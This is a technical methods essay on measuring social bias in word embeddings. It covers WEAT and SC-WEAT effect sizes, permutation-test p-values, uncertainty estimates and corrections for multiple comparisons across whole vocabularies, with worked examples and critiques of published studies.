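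So although the effect size cancels differences in scale between embeddings, an embedding with an effect size of 1.6 doesn't necessarily contain a stronger association than one with 1.3. A method for removing bias could even shrink every association and raise the effect size, if it reduced the variation within the groups more than the gap between them. The conversion formula shows that the effect size depends on the ratio of the gap to the variation, so the 2022 version of the analysis goes too far in concluding that it depends on the variation and not on the gap. The more moderate 2024 paper accepts that large differences in effect size probably reveal real differences in bias, and recommends the WEAT for confirming that a bias exists, not for measuring its size.

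Schröder and colleagues also propose their own measure, SAME. It divides a word's association score by the distance between the poles' average vectors. The result is the cosine between the word's vector and the direction from one pole to the other, so it always lies between −1 and 1. Averaging the absolute values over all target words gives a score that meets both requirements. To show the pattern, they add the mean of the signed values, called skew, and their standard deviation, called stereotype. SAME avoids the reversal in the table because variation between words no longer shrinks the result. However, when the poles are very close together, the direction between them may be mostly noise, and dividing by the small distance amplifies that noise.

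### Averaging before dividing

Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak argue that dividing by the standard deviation of the association scores makes weak evidence look strong, because each score is already a difference between two averages, and averages vary less than the cosines that go into them.

They take 0.08 as a realistic standard deviation for single cosines. If the cosines vary independently, association scores have a standard deviation of 0.040 with eight words per pole and 0.023 with 25. If the true means of two target groups differ by 0.04, the effect size will then be around 0.9 with eight words per pole and 1.3 with 25, although the association is the same. In real embeddings, some of the variation comes from the target words themselves and doesn't shrink as the poles get longer, so the increase would be smaller, but effect sizes from lists of different lengths are still not strictly comparable.

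To show that noise alone can produce a large effect size, Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak drew random cosines for 16 target words, with no real difference between the groups, and deliberately picked an unusual sample with an effect size of 1.27. A plot of its individual cosines showed no clear pattern apart from a few outliers, which is a good reason to look at the individual cosines before trusting an effect size. The example is a weak argument that chance explains published results, because fewer than 1% of samples would be this extreme under their assumptions.

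As an alternative, they model each cosine distance separately. For each target word, the model jointly estimates the average distance to words from its stereotype, words from other groups' stereotypes, neutral words about people and other neutral words, along with the uncertainty in each average. For word lists on religion, gender and race, it gave wide ranges of plausible values and mostly small differences between the categories. They conclude that short word lists usually provide no strong reason to claim a systematic bias. Those lists come from work on another measure, so the conclusion doesn't apply directly to the ten tests of 2017, but the neutral control words are still worth copying.

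### Different patterns behind one number

Because adding the same amount to every score leaves the effect size unchanged, the flower example's 1.59 is compatible with several patterns:

| Added to every score | Flowers' mean | Insects' mean | Pattern | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07 | 0.00 | Flowers pleasant, insects neither | 1.59 |
| 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.05 | Both pleasant | 1.59 |
| −0.035 | 0.035 | −0.035 | Flowers pleasant, insects unpleasant | 1.59 |
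| −0.12 | −0.05 | −0.12 | Both unpleasant | 1.59 |

Each group can lean towards one pole, towards the other or towards neither, so there are nine possible patterns for the two groups together. The Multilevel Embedding Association Test (ML-EAT), from 2024, separates them by reporting results at three levels:

1. The usual WEAT effect size for the two groups.
2. A separate effect size for each target group, which shows whether that group leans towards A or B.
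3. The association of each target group with each pole, which gives four average cosines.

Suppose the flowers' average cosines are 0.22 with the pleasant words and 0.15 with the unpleasant ones, and the insects' are 0.18 with both. These four averages show that the insects lean neither way and that the flowers account for the whole gap of 0.07. They would also show whether one group was much closer than the other to both poles, which could mean that the groups differ in something other than pleasantness, such as how often people write about feelings when they mention each group.

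The separate effect sizes at the second level also involve dividing by a standard deviation, so a small but consistent lean can still look strong. The four averages don't have this problem, and any program that calculates a WEAT already computes the cosines used to find them.

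## Testing for statistical significance

Any two groups of words are likely to differ a little in their mean scores, so an effect size above zero can arise by chance. The WEAT and the SC-WEAT both use a permutation test to judge whether it did. Bianchi and colleagues cite a 1957 paper by Dwass for this method. The test shuffles the group labels many times, and the p-value is the proportion of shuffles in which the groups differ at least as much as the real ones. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05.

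### Reassigning the target words

In the WEAT, the target words change groups, and each keeps its association score. There are 70 ways to divide the four flowers and four insects of the earlier example into two groups of four. All eight scores add up to 0.28, so if the first group's scores add up to S, the test statistic is S − (0.28 − S), or 2S − 0.28. These three splits have the highest values:

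| First group | Sum | Test statistic |
|---|---|---|
| tulip, daisy, lily, bee | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| tulip, daisy, lily, clover (the real flowers) | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| tulip, daisy, bee, clover | 0.27 | 0.26 |

In words, the formula in the 2017 paper is

p = (number of splits with a greater test statistic than the real one) / (number of possible splits)

Only one of the 70 splits has a larger test statistic than the real split, so p is 1/70, or 0.014. If the test also counted ties, it would include the real split, and p would be 2/70, or 0.029.

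The p-value should count every arrangement that scores at least as high as the real grouping, because the real grouping is one of the arrangements that chance could produce. If only strictly higher scores count, p can be zero. Ethayarajh and colleagues report p-values of 0.0 for tests with one word in each group, including the one in which *dog* and *cat* differ by 0.001, and call such results highly significant. Two words allow only two splits, so the strict rule gives a p-value of 0 if the first word scores higher and 0.5 if it scores lower. The "at least" rule gives 0.5 and 1, so no such test could be significant.

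In the 2017 paper, the description of the test doesn't match the formula. Caliskan and colleagues describe a random permutation of the attribute words that produces "the observed (or greater) difference", but their formula permutes the target words and counts only greater differences. For the disease test, the formula gives 924 ways to divide the 12 target words in half, while the description implies 3,432 ways to divide the 14 attribute words in half. According to the supplement to *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, the code used by Caliskan and colleagues permuted the target words.

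The usual test keeps the poles fixed, so it can give a low p-value even if a single attribute word, such as *cancer*, produces the whole difference between two groups of target words. Permuting the attribute words is also a legitimate test, and it would reveal this. Running both tests takes little extra work.

The p-value is the same whether the test uses the sum, the difference between the means or the effect size, because the standard deviation over all the target words is the same in every split. *Global Voices, Local Biases* replaces the sums with means to allow groups of different sizes. This doesn't change the p-value as long as every split keeps the original group sizes.

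### Counting or sampling the splits

The number of possible splits rises steeply with the length of the lists:

| Words per group | Possible splits | Smallest possible p, one-sided, with "at least" |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.014 |
| 6 | 924 | 0.0011 |
| 8 | 12,870 | 0.00008 |
| 25 | about 1.26 × 10¹⁴ | about 8 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

With three words per group, no result can have a p-value below 0.05. With 25, there are too many splits to check, so programs draw a random sample. If b of m random splits have a statistic at least as large as the real one, the p-value is

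p = (b + 1) / (m + 1)

Adding one to both counts includes the real grouping and keeps p above zero. The correction matters only when b is small. For the test of mathematics and arts, the PsychWordVec manual reports b = 173 from 10,000 random splits, which gives p = 0.0173. The correction would make this 0.0174.

Estimating the p-value p from m sampled splits adds an error with a standard deviation of about √(p(1 − p)/m). For that test, this is 0.0013, which is too small to matter. For a p-value near 0.05, it is 0.002 with 10,000 splits and 0.007 with 1,000, which could move a borderline result across the threshold.

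According to the supplement to *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, Caliskan and colleagues (2017) drew 100,000 random splits, fitted a normal curve to the resulting statistics, and took the p-value from the tail of the curve instead of counting splits. This let them report a p-value below 10⁻⁷ for flowers and insects, although counting 100,000 splits cannot show a p-value much below 10⁻⁵. The curve is only approximate. For mathematics and arts with word2vec vectors, they published a p-value of 0.027, while PsychWordVec counts 221 of 10,000 splits, or 0.0221. The gap is about three times the sampling error, so the curve is a likelier cause than chance.

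The normal curve also makes the p-value easy to estimate. Over all splits, the difference between the group means has a standard deviation of 2/√N times that of the scores, where N is the number of target words and the scores' standard deviation uses N − 1. A real difference therefore lies

z = effect size × √N / 2

standard deviations from zero. The ten effect sizes of 2017, put into this formula, give p-values consistent with all ten published ones. In those tests, then, the p-value adds nothing to the effect size and the length of the lists. The test of careers and family has an effect size of 1.81 from 16 names, and one of the tests of European and African American names has 1.28 from 32. Both have a p-value of about 0.00015.

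*Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) warns that a large effect size doesn't guarantee greater significance. *Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* uses the p-value as a relative measure, with values near 0.5 suggesting less of a stereotype. When the word lists stay the same, the p-value mostly repeats the information in the effect size.

### One-sided and two-sided tests

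The 2017 formula is one-sided, since it counts only splits in which the first group leans further towards A. A two-sided test also counts equally large differences in the other direction. Every split has a mirror image with the opposite sign, so when the groups are equal in size the two-sided p-value is double the smaller of the two one-sided values. The flower example now has four possible p-values:

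| | Greater than | At least |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided | 1/70 = 0.014 | 2/70 = 0.029 |
| Two-sided | 2/70 = 0.029 | 4/70 = 0.057 |

Three are significant at the usual level and one is not, so a study should state which version it used.

A one-sided test is reasonable if the researcher fixed the direction in advance. Caliskan and colleagues could do this because they were repeating studies of people. But a one-sided test can miss a strong result in the other direction. Ono and colleagues compared instruments with weapons using vectors from the language model GPT-2 and got an effect size of −0.87 with a one-sided p-value of 0.9993. They classify this as not significant, but a two-sided p-value would be about 0.0014, which means that the weapons lean significantly further towards "pleasant" than the instruments do in those vectors.

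*Global Voices, Local Biases* treats a one-sided p-value above 0.95, together with a negative effect size, as significant in the reverse direction. But accepting both p below 0.05 and p above 0.95 raises the false positive rate from 5% to 10%. Keeping the rate at 5% requires cutoffs of 0.025 and 0.975, which amounts to a two-sided test.

Software differs on these choices. PsychWordVec runs a two-sided test by default, which its manual recommends as more conservative, and draws 10,000 random splits. It uses the strict "greater than" rule. If there are fewer possible splits than samples requested, it checks them all, so with eight words per group, requesting 13,000 samples instead of 10,000 should produce an exact result. In an SC-WEAT, however, it always samples.

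Chan's *Speedy Word Embedding Association Test and Extras Using R* documents another R package, sweater, which draws 9,999 random splits by default. This number suits the add-one correction, because the real grouping brings the total to 10,000. The package also has an exact test, but Chan warns that it takes unreasonably long with more than ten target words in total. A computer can quickly add up stored scores for 12,870 splits, so the slowness probably comes from how the function is written.

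### Reassigning the attribute words for a single word

With only one target word, there is nothing to exchange between X and Y. The SC-WEAT therefore shuffles the attribute words between A and B. Chuthamsatid, Potka and Thomo, in *Word Embedding Bias in Large Language Models*, describe the procedure:

1. Calculate the word's cosine with every attribute word and the difference between the two poles' means.
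2. Reassign the attribute words to the two poles at random, leaving the cosines unchanged.
3. Calculate the difference again, and repeat this 10,000 times.
4. Compare the real difference with the shuffled ones.

The earlier examples, *holiday* and *ticket*, had four attribute words per pole, so there are again 70 splits. For *holiday*, the pleasant words' cosines add up to 1.30. Swapping the lowest of them, 0.25, for the highest unpleasant one, 0.28, gives 1.33, and no other split reaches 1.30. Counting splits that score at least as high as the real one, the one-sided p-value is 2/70, or 0.029. For *ticket*, every pleasant word has a higher cosine than any unpleasant word, so the real split is the most extreme and p is 1/70, or 0.014. *Ticket* therefore has the more significant result and the larger effect size, although *holiday* leans much further.

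### The effect size needed for significance

A t-test gives a rough idea of how large an SC-WEAT effect size must be to reach significance. Half the effect size is a correlation, r, and the usual test of a correlation is

t = r √(N − 2) / √(1 − r²)

where N is now the number of attribute words in both poles together. Solving for the effect size gives

effect size needed = 2t / √(t² + N − 2)

With eight words per pole, N is 16, and t must be at least 1.76 in a one-sided test or 2.14 in a two-sided one. The thresholds below are approximations derived in this way, not published values:

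| Words per pole | One-sided, p below 0.05 | Two-sided, p below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.99 | 1.15 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| 16 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| 25 | 0.47 | 0.56 |

These figures assume a standard deviation that divides by N. Dividing by N − 1 instead lowers the thresholds for eight words per pole to 0.82 and 0.96. The same values apply to the WEAT, with words per target group in place of words per pole, so they can be checked against Ono and colleagues' tests with eight words per group. In those tests, an effect size of 0.81 had a one-sided p-value of 0.0525, and one of 0.92 had 0.0314.

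By this approximation, a "medium" effect size of 0.5 cannot be significant with eight words per pole. Chuthamsatid and colleagues select words with an effect size of at least 0.50 and a p-value below 0.05, using eight words for each gender and ten for each racial group. With lists this short, the effect size requirement excludes almost no words that meet the p-value requirement. When they count words by strength, they label effect sizes from 0.50 to 0.79 "medium bias", although hardly any words in that range could be significant with the gender lists.

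The approximation fails only when the cosines follow an unusual pattern. Suppose that a word has a cosine of 0.60 with one pleasant word, 0.201 with the other seven and 0.200 with all eight unpleasant words. The effect size is only 0.53, because the outlier inflates the standard deviation. But p is 1/12,870, because no other split gives the pleasant pole as high a total. The result is significant only because the cosines with the other seven pleasant words are 0.001 higher than those with the unpleasant words, which is another reason to look at the individual cosines.

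Short lists also make it easy to miss a real association. *Evaluating Bias In Dutch Word Embeddings* (2020) treats a p-value above 0.05 as a sign that the bias is insignificant. But with eight words per group, an effect size of 0.8 can have a p-value above 0.05, so a non-significant result may only mean that the lists were too short.

### Exchangeability and hand-picked words

A permutation test relies on exchangeability, which means that if the null hypothesis is true, swapping the labels of any words leaves the probabilities of the scores unchanged. In a drug trial, researchers can guarantee this by deciding at random who gets the drug. Words such as *tulip* and *wasp* are not assigned at random to the categories of flower and insect, so the test does not have that guarantee here.

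A low p-value doesn't identify the cause of a difference. If the flower names were rarer than the insect names, or more often had a second meaning, their scores could also differ for that reason. The test could then correctly detect a difference that has little to do with pleasantness.

Related words cause another problem, because the test counts each as a separate piece of evidence. Suppose the flower example also included capitalised forms, such as *Tulip* and *Wasp*, each with exactly the same score as its lower-case form. The effect size would stay at 1.59. But there would now be 12,870 splits, and only ten would have a statistic at least as large as the real one. The p-value would fall from 0.029 to 0.0008 without any new information. The PsychWordVec manual's example, with *king* and *King* against *queen* and *Queen*, includes such duplicates. Near-synonyms such as *sad* and *gloomy*,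 both in the list for mental disease, cause the same problem to a lesser degree.

The words in a test are not a random sample of their categories, so the p-value applies only to those words. To generalise to flowers as a whole, a researcher would need to draw flower names at random from a long list. España-Bonet and Barrón-Cedeño got mixed results with lists from volunteers, which shows that the choice of words matters.

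### Matched pairs

The usual gender lists violate exchangeability, but this is easy to fix. *He* and *she* are both pronouns and occur in similar sentences, so a word that is close to one is usually close to the other. The ordinary SC-WEAT shuffle ignores this pairing and treats the variation between pairs as noise.

A sign-flip test keeps each male word paired with its female counterpart. For each pair, it takes the target word's cosine with the male word minus its cosine with the female word. If gender makes no difference, each result is as likely to be positive as negative. With eight pairs, there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to assign the signs, and the p-value is the share of these assignments whose total is at least as large as the observed total.

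Suppose that *referee* has cosines with the eight female words from 0.10 to 0.45 in steps of 0.05, and that its cosine with each male word is 0.02 higher than with the female partner. The SC-WEAT effect size is only 0.17, because the cosines vary so much between pairs, and the t-test approximation gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.37. But the small lean towards "male" appears in all eight pairs, so in the sign-flip test the real arrangement has the largest total of the 256 possible, and p is 1/256, or about 0.004.

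This test needs at least five pairs to reach significance if it is one-sided (p = 1/32, or 0.031) and six if it is two-sided. The words in each pair should differ only in gender, but *his* and *hers* differ in other ways too. If most male words were more frequent than their female partners, frequency alone could produce a consistent difference. The method also works in a WEAT whose target words form pairs, as when male and female terms are the targets and mathematics and arts are the poles. It doesn't suit the standard valence lists, because *laughter* and *joy* have no natural partners among the unpleasant words. PsychWordVec's example lists place the gender words in matching order, but the function has no option for a paired test.

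### Uncertainty from the vectors and the corpus

The permutation test treats the vectors as exact. A different training run or sample of texts would have produced different vectors, and the p-value doesn't account for either source of variation.

*The Geometry of Culture* (2018) describes a bootstrap that estimates how much a result depends on the choice of texts. To get a 90% interval, one draws 20 new corpora of the original size from the original texts, allowing repeats, and trains a model on each. The interval runs from the second-lowest to the second-highest of the 20 results. A 95% interval uses 40 corpora in the same way. Words that are rare or appear in very different contexts get wide intervals. With so few models, the ends of the interval are rough estimates, but each extra model requires another full training run.

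Vallebueno, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Uncertainty in Word Embeddings*, developed a cheaper method for GloVe, called GloVe-V. It measures how precisely the counts of neighbouring words determine a word's vector. With the neighbour vectors c_j and the constants in GloVe's equation fixed, finding the word's own vector, w_i, is a weighted regression, and the uncertainty in w_i follows from a standard formula:

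Σ_i = σ_i² [ Σ_j f(X_ij) c_j c_jᵀ ]⁻¹

Σ_i on the left is the table of variances and covariances for the numbers in word i's vector, σ_i² measures the errors left after the fit, and f(X_ij) is the weight GloVe gives to a pair of words that occur together X_ij times. The sum covers every word that occurs near word i, so a word with many neighbours has a large sum and therefore a small variance. A researcher can then draw many plausible versions of each vector, calculate the WEAT effect size each time, and report the range.

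Vallebueno and colleagues compared effect sizes for gender associations in American English texts from 1900 to 1999. The effect size for gender with careers and family was significantly larger than the one for gender with mathematics and arts (p < 0.001). It was also larger than the one for gender with science and arts, but that difference was not significant (p = 0.11). An ordinary permutation test can't make these comparisons, because it only tests each effect size against zero.

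They also compared how close Asian and white surnames are to 20 words that portray people as outsiders, such as *bizarre*. Researchers often drop rare surnames because their vectors are unreliable. Doing so here would have exaggerated the result, because the measured bias against Asian surnames was stronger among the frequent ones, many of which belong to historical figures such as *Mao*. With GloVe-V, researchers can keep the rare names, and the uncertainty in their vectors widens the interval.

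GloVe-V needs the original table of counts, which rarely comes with downloaded vectors. It also works only for words that have more distinct neighbours than the vector has numbers. In a collection of *New York Times* articles, 36% of words met this condition with 300-number vectors and 96% with 50-number vectors. GloVe-V does not replace the bootstrap, because the two measure different kinds of uncertainty. If many documents use a rare word in the same way, its vector may vary little when the documents change, but is still uncertain because it is based on few counts. If a word is common in only a few documents, its many counts may leave little uncertainty, but its vector may vary a lot when the documents change. GloVe-V intervals do not account for the choice of documents, the training settings or any error in the neighbour vectors, so they are likely to be too narrow as a measure of total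 uncertainty.

Averaging scores doesn't make the permutation test's p-value wrong, although Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak extend their criticism of averaging to the test. In the null model they use, all cosines come from the same distribution, so the target words are exchangeable and at most 5% of samples will have a p-value of 0.05 or less.

A hierarchical Bayesian model instead replaces the single p-value with a range of plausible values for the average cosine distance, both for each target word and for the target words as a whole. It assumes that the individual words' averages vary around a common value, so it pulls extreme estimates towards that value, especially for words with little data. In a check on religious words with vectors trained on Reddit, the model described the data well: about 90% of the real cosine distances fell within its 89% intervals. However, it has no term for individual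 attribute words, so it treats the cosine distances between *greedy* and all 15 target words as separate observations, even if *greedy* is unusually close to religious words in general. This can make the ranges too narrow.

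## Scoring a whole vocabulary

The SC-WEAT needs only one target word, so a researcher can run it on every word in an embedding and see which words lean most strongly towards each pole. This can reveal associations that nobody thought to test. It also produces thousands of effect sizes, and many would look large even if no word had a real leaning.

### Running the test on every word

Files of ready-made vectors usually list their words from most to least frequent, so the first 10,000 entries are the 10,000 most frequent words. After choosing the poles, a researcher can proceed as follows:

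1. Decide which entries to score. Web-crawl vocabularies contain numbers, punctuation marks and separate capitalised forms. Leave out the attribute words.
2. Calculate each word's cosine with every attribute word. For 100,000 words and 16 attribute words, this gives 1.6 million cosines, which a laptop can compute in seconds.
3. Calculate each word's association score, effect size and p-value. The 12,870 ways to split 16 attribute words are the same for every word, so the program has to list them only once.
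4. Sort the words by association score, and mark those with low effect sizes.
5. Group the words at each end into topics.

The usual method for the last step is k-means clustering. It starts with k points in the vector space, assigns each word to the nearest point, and moves each point to the average of its words, repeating the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Researchers often choose k by the "elbow" method, raising k until extra clusters no longer make the groups much tighter.

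### Gender in GloVe and fastText

The 2022 study by Caliskan and colleagues applied this approach to gender, using the standard lists of eight female and eight male words. The GloVe vectors were the web-crawl set from the 2017 paper. The fastText vectors came from 600 billion tokens of a later crawl, which ran to May 2017. The table gives the number of GloVe words that lean female, then the number that lean male:

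| Most frequent words | Any effect size | Above 0.2 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7, 93 | 2, 75 | 1, 15 | 1, 6 |
| 1,000 | 226, 774 | 117, 578 | 37, 178 | 17, 49 |
| 10,000 | 3,503, 6,497 | 2,343, 5,008 | 1,229, 2,686 | 611, 1,187 |
| 100,000 | 45,033, 54,967 | 34,170, 43,568 | 20,671, 27,272 | 11,373, 14,369 |

The male share falls from 93% of the top 100 words to 55% of the top 100,000, and in fastText from 83% to 57%. Caliskan and colleagues see this as evidence of a "masculine default", the treatment of men as the standard case, in the English of the internet. They also describe fastText as less biased and suggest that the representation of women improved between the two crawls. But the male share of the top 100,000 words is slightly higher in fastText, which doesn't fit that account. The two sets of vectors also differ in algorithm, so the date of the crawl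 is only one possible explanation for the differences between them.

The clusters contain the 1,000 most frequent GloVe words in each direction with an effect size of at least 0.5 and a p-value below 0.05. With attribute lists this short, the p-value requirement in effect raises the minimum effect size to more than 0.8. Only 611 female-leaning words in the top 10,000 exceed 0.8, so the female list must extend to rarer words than the male list.

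Each list gave 11 clusters. The female ones include beauty, fashion, cooking, health and relationships, and two clusters of sexual content. The male ones include engineering, big technology companies, sports, religion, and war. Some clusters fit no obvious stereotype. One male cluster consists of numbers, dates and measurements, another of foreign words such as *que* and *del*, and one female cluster contains advertising words such as *CLICK* and *FREE*.

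Related words tend to get similar scores, so a cluster of them is weaker evidence than the same number of unrelated words. Clustering the whole vocabulary into topics first and then comparing how far each topic leans would be more informative.

The study's other results are mixed. Among the 10,000 most frequent GloVe words leaning each way, 857 of the female-leaning words are adjectives, compared with 495 of the male-leaning ones, but the gap is smaller in fastText (570 to 524). Verbs are more common among female-leaning words in GloVe (769 to 594) and among male-leaning words in fastText (613 to 482). Caliskan and colleagues also compared the scores with people's ratings of nearly 20,000 words. In GloVe, female-leaning words are rated slightly more pleasant (a rank correlation of 0.07), while male-leaning words are rated higher for arousal (0.12) and dominance (0.20). These correlations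 are statistically significant because there are so many words, but even the largest accounts for only 4% of the variation in ranks.

### Five newer models

Chuthamsatid and colleagues, at the University of Victoria, repeated the analysis in 2025 with five newer embedding models. They took the words from GloVe's vocabulary but the vectors from the newer models. The percentages of words that lean male are as follows:

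| Model | Top 100 | Top 1,000 | Top 10,000 | Top 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGE | 86% | 79% | 66% | 46% |
| OpenAI | 38% | 36% | 33% | 37% |
| Cohere | 79% | 71% | 66% | 67% |
| Google | 69% | 72% | 70% | 71% |
| Microsoft | 83% | 80% | 81% | 86% |

OpenAI's model is the exception, with 62% of the top 100 words and 63% of the top 100,000 leaning female. The last figure for BGE comes from the study's word counts, but the study's text and chart give 54% male. The top 100 words also differ from those in the 2022 study because Chuthamsatid and colleagues removed very common function words, words of one or two letters, and anything with digits or punctuation.

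They used the same method for race, with ten ChatGPT-generated words per group. The White list includes *British*, *French* and *Caucasian*, the Black list includes *Haitian*, *Kenyan* and *African-American*, and the Asian list includes *Thai*, *Pakistani* and *Brown*. Most of these words are nationalities, so the comparison reflects how people write about countries as much as how they write about race. *White*, *Black* and *Brown* are also colours and surnames.

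Depending on the model, 81% to 96% of the top 100,000 words lean towards White rather than Black, and 78% to 93% lean towards Asian rather than Black. Chuthamsatid and colleagues conclude that the models underrepresent Black associations. But the same ten words form the Black pole in both comparisons. If those words are far from most of the vocabulary, perhaps because *Congolese* and *Haitian* occur mainly in specialised texts, almost every word will lean towards the other pole both times. A second list of Black attribute words, without nationalities, would have helped to check this.

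### Multiple comparisons

A p-value below 0.05 is fairly strong evidence about one word chosen in advance. But among 100,000 words with no real leaning, about 5,000 would pass the same test by chance, which is known as the problem of multiple comparisons.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of even one false positive below 5%. For 100,000 words, the threshold would be 0.0000005. With eight words per pole, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/12,870, or about 0.00016, so no word could pass, however strongly it leaned.

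Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed a less strict goal. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false positives among the results that a researcher declares significant. To keep it below a level q, such as 5%, for m tests:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the k-th smallest with k × q/m.
3. Find the largest k for which the p-value is no greater than this limit, and accept the first k results.

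One of their examples is a trial of two heart-attack treatments with 15 comparisons. The four smallest p-values were 0.0001, 0.0004, 0.0019 and 0.0095, the last for a difference in deaths. Bonferroni's threshold is 0.05/15 = 0.0033, so only three results pass. Under the new procedure, the limit for the fourth is 4 × 0.05/15 = 0.0133, so the difference in deaths also passes.

This approach suits a vocabulary search, because a few false entries in a long list do little harm. But with 100,000 words, eight words per pole and q at 5%, at least 311 words would need the smallest possible two-sided p-value before any could pass. Chance alone would produce about 16 such words. Longer attribute lists make smaller p-values possible if the program also samples enough splits.

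The words' scores are not independent because they all use the same attribute vectors. *Statistical analysis of high-dimensional biomedical data* explains that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure remains valid when p-values are positively correlated, and that a stricter version covers more general kinds of dependence. Neither vocabulary study reports a correction for multiple comparisons.

### How many words would pass by chance

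Neither study compares its counts with chance. The "shuffled labels" column below is a new calculation that uses the t-test approximation for eight words per pole and counts effect sizes in both directions. The other columns add up the published GloVe counts.

| Effect size | Shuffled labels | Top 1,000 | Top 10,000 | Top 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.2 | 71% | 69.5% | 73.5% | 77.7% |
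| Above 0.5 | 35% | 21.5% | 39.2% | 47.9% |
| Above 0.8 | 12.5% | 6.6% | 18.0% | 25.7% |

With shuffled labels, most words would have at least a "small" effect size, so we can learn little from the counts above 0.2. The counts above 0.8 are more informative. Among the top 100,000 words, about 12,500 would exceed 0.8 by chance, and in GloVe 25,742 do. That is about twice as many, but it also suggests that nearly half of these large effect sizes could be noise. Among the top 10,000 words, that share is about 70%.

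The top 1,000 words show the opposite pattern. Only 66 exceed 0.8, about half the number that shuffling would produce, and FastText also has 66. Real associations should raise the count above chance, so a count this far below it suggests that shuffling is a poor model of chance for these lists.

### Why matched pairs lower the count

Shuffling ignores the pairing of the gender words. The real poles always separate the two members of a pair, such as *he* and *she*, so whatever they share cancels out of the association score. This shared part remains in the standard deviation, which makes the effect size smaller. Shuffling often puts *he* and *she* in the same pole, so their shared part no longer cancels.

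Let ρ be the correlation between a word's cosines with the two members of each pair. For words with no real leaning, effect sizes spread around zero about √(1 − ρ) times as widely as shuffling predicts. If ρ is one third, about 7% of such words would exceed 0.8, close to the figure for the top 1,000, and if ρ is 0.5, about 4% would. These percentages assume that the cosines follow a normal distribution. Some words have real leanings, so the true ρ is probably higher than one third.

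If the same correlation also holds for rarer words, the 25.7% for the top 100,000 should be compared with about 7%, not 12.5%, and a smaller share of the large effect sizes is noise. The sign-flip test for matched pairs would give each word a more suitable p-value, but with eight pairs the smallest possible two-sided value is 2/256, which is too coarse for a search of this size.

Efron (2008), in *Microarrays, Empirical Bayes and the Two-Groups Model*, describes a similar problem in genetics. One study compared the activity of 7,680 genes in four men with HIV and four without it. The genes correspond to the target words here, and the eight men to the attribute words. The test statistics varied only about three quarters as much as theory predicted. Efron therefore replaced the theoretical curve with a normal curve fitted to the middle of the distribution, assuming that most genes there had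 no real effect. At a false discovery rate of 10%, this raised the number of discoveries from 22 to 180. In a study of breast cancer genes, the statistics varied more than theory predicted, and the same correction reduced the number of discoveries from 107 to none.

Attribute lists can also cause too many words to pass. If the words within one pole resemble each other in some irrelevant way, as the adjectives in the short unpleasant list do, their cosines rise and fall together, so effect sizes vary more than shuffling predicts. Efron points out that permutation cannot detect this kind of dependence.

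### A shift common to all words

The share of words leaning each way has a separate weakness. The association score is w · d, where d is the vector from one pole's average to the other's. Suppose that all word vectors share a component m. The score is then

s(w, A, B) = m · d + (w − m) · d

The first term is the same for every word. If the male words lie slightly closer to the shared component than the female words do, every score moves towards "male", even for words unrelated to gender.

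The GloVe counts give a rough idea of the size of such a shift. In the top 1,000 words, the median effect size is about −0.25 (negative means male), and the scores near the middle have a standard deviation of about 0.35. If the scores were symmetrical around zero with that standard deviation, moving them all by −0.26 would turn an even split into 77% male. The published figure could therefore come largely from one difference between the poles that affects every word's score, rather than from 774 separate associations with men.

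A general shift could still reflect something real, such as more writing about men, but two results suggest caution. Of the 10,000 most frequent male-leaning words in GloVe, 677 are numbers, dates or measurements. The male share of the top 100,000 words also ranges from 37% to 86% across the five newer models, even though the words and poles are the same. Word frequency is one likely cause. *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings and Its Impact on Bias Metrics* (2022) found that changing how often *he* occurs in the training text shifts the scores of male, female and neutral words alike.

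A better question is whether a topic leans further than the rest of the vocabulary. Chuthamsatid and colleagues selected 622 words that all five models place close to the names of big technology companies. Their counts allow this comparison:

| Model | Male share, all 100,000 words | Male share, technology words |
|---|---|---|
| BGE | 46% | 48% |
| OpenAI | 37% | 31% |
| Cohere | 67% | 81% |
| Google | 71% | 81% |
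| Microsoft | 86% | 90% |

Microsoft's model has the highest male share for technology words, but most words in that model lean male. The difference between the male share for technology words and the share for the whole vocabulary is larger for Cohere and Google. In the 2022 study, 62% of 965 technology words lean male, but so do 55% of GloVe's top 100,000 words and 65% of its top 10,000. Subtracting the vocabulary's median score from each word's score makes the same adjustment for individual words. The result shows whether a word leans further towards "male" than a typical word does, but not whether the vocabulary as a whole leans male.

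### Testing words chosen for their scores

A significance test on clusters is circular if their words were chosen for leaning strongly towards one pole. Ferrer-Aran, van Nuenen and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering and Interpreting Biased Concepts in Online Communities*, scored the vocabularies of Reddit forums for gender. They multiplied each word's score by a measure of its frequency rank, so that rare words would not dominate, and clustered the words with the highest products. They then ran a WEAT on the clusters and kept those that were significant at a false discovery rate of 10%. Because they had already selected the words for their gender scores, a significant difference between male and female clusters was almost guaranteed, and correcting for the number of tests doesn't fix this.

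*What are the biases in my word embedding?* avoids the problem by repeating the selection in every simulation of chance. Its algorithm sorts first names into 12 groups and the 30,000 most frequent lower-case words into 64 topics, then finds the three words in each topic that lean most towards each group. To estimate how strong these associations would be by chance, it applies the same random rotation to all the name vectors, searches again for the best three words, and repeats this 10,000 times. Unlike shuffling, this ensures that similar names stay similar, because rotation does not change the angles between them.

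At a false discovery rate of 5%, the algorithm found 235 significant associations in word2vec, 160 in fastText and 442 in GloVe. For the 12 highest-ranked topics in each set of vectors, crowd workers guessed which group of names a stereotype would link to each set of words, choosing from about eight groups on average. Their most common answer matched the algorithm's for 72% of the associations in word2vec and 80% in fastText, but only 48% in GloVe, which had the largest number of significant associations.

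## Checking scores against outside evidence

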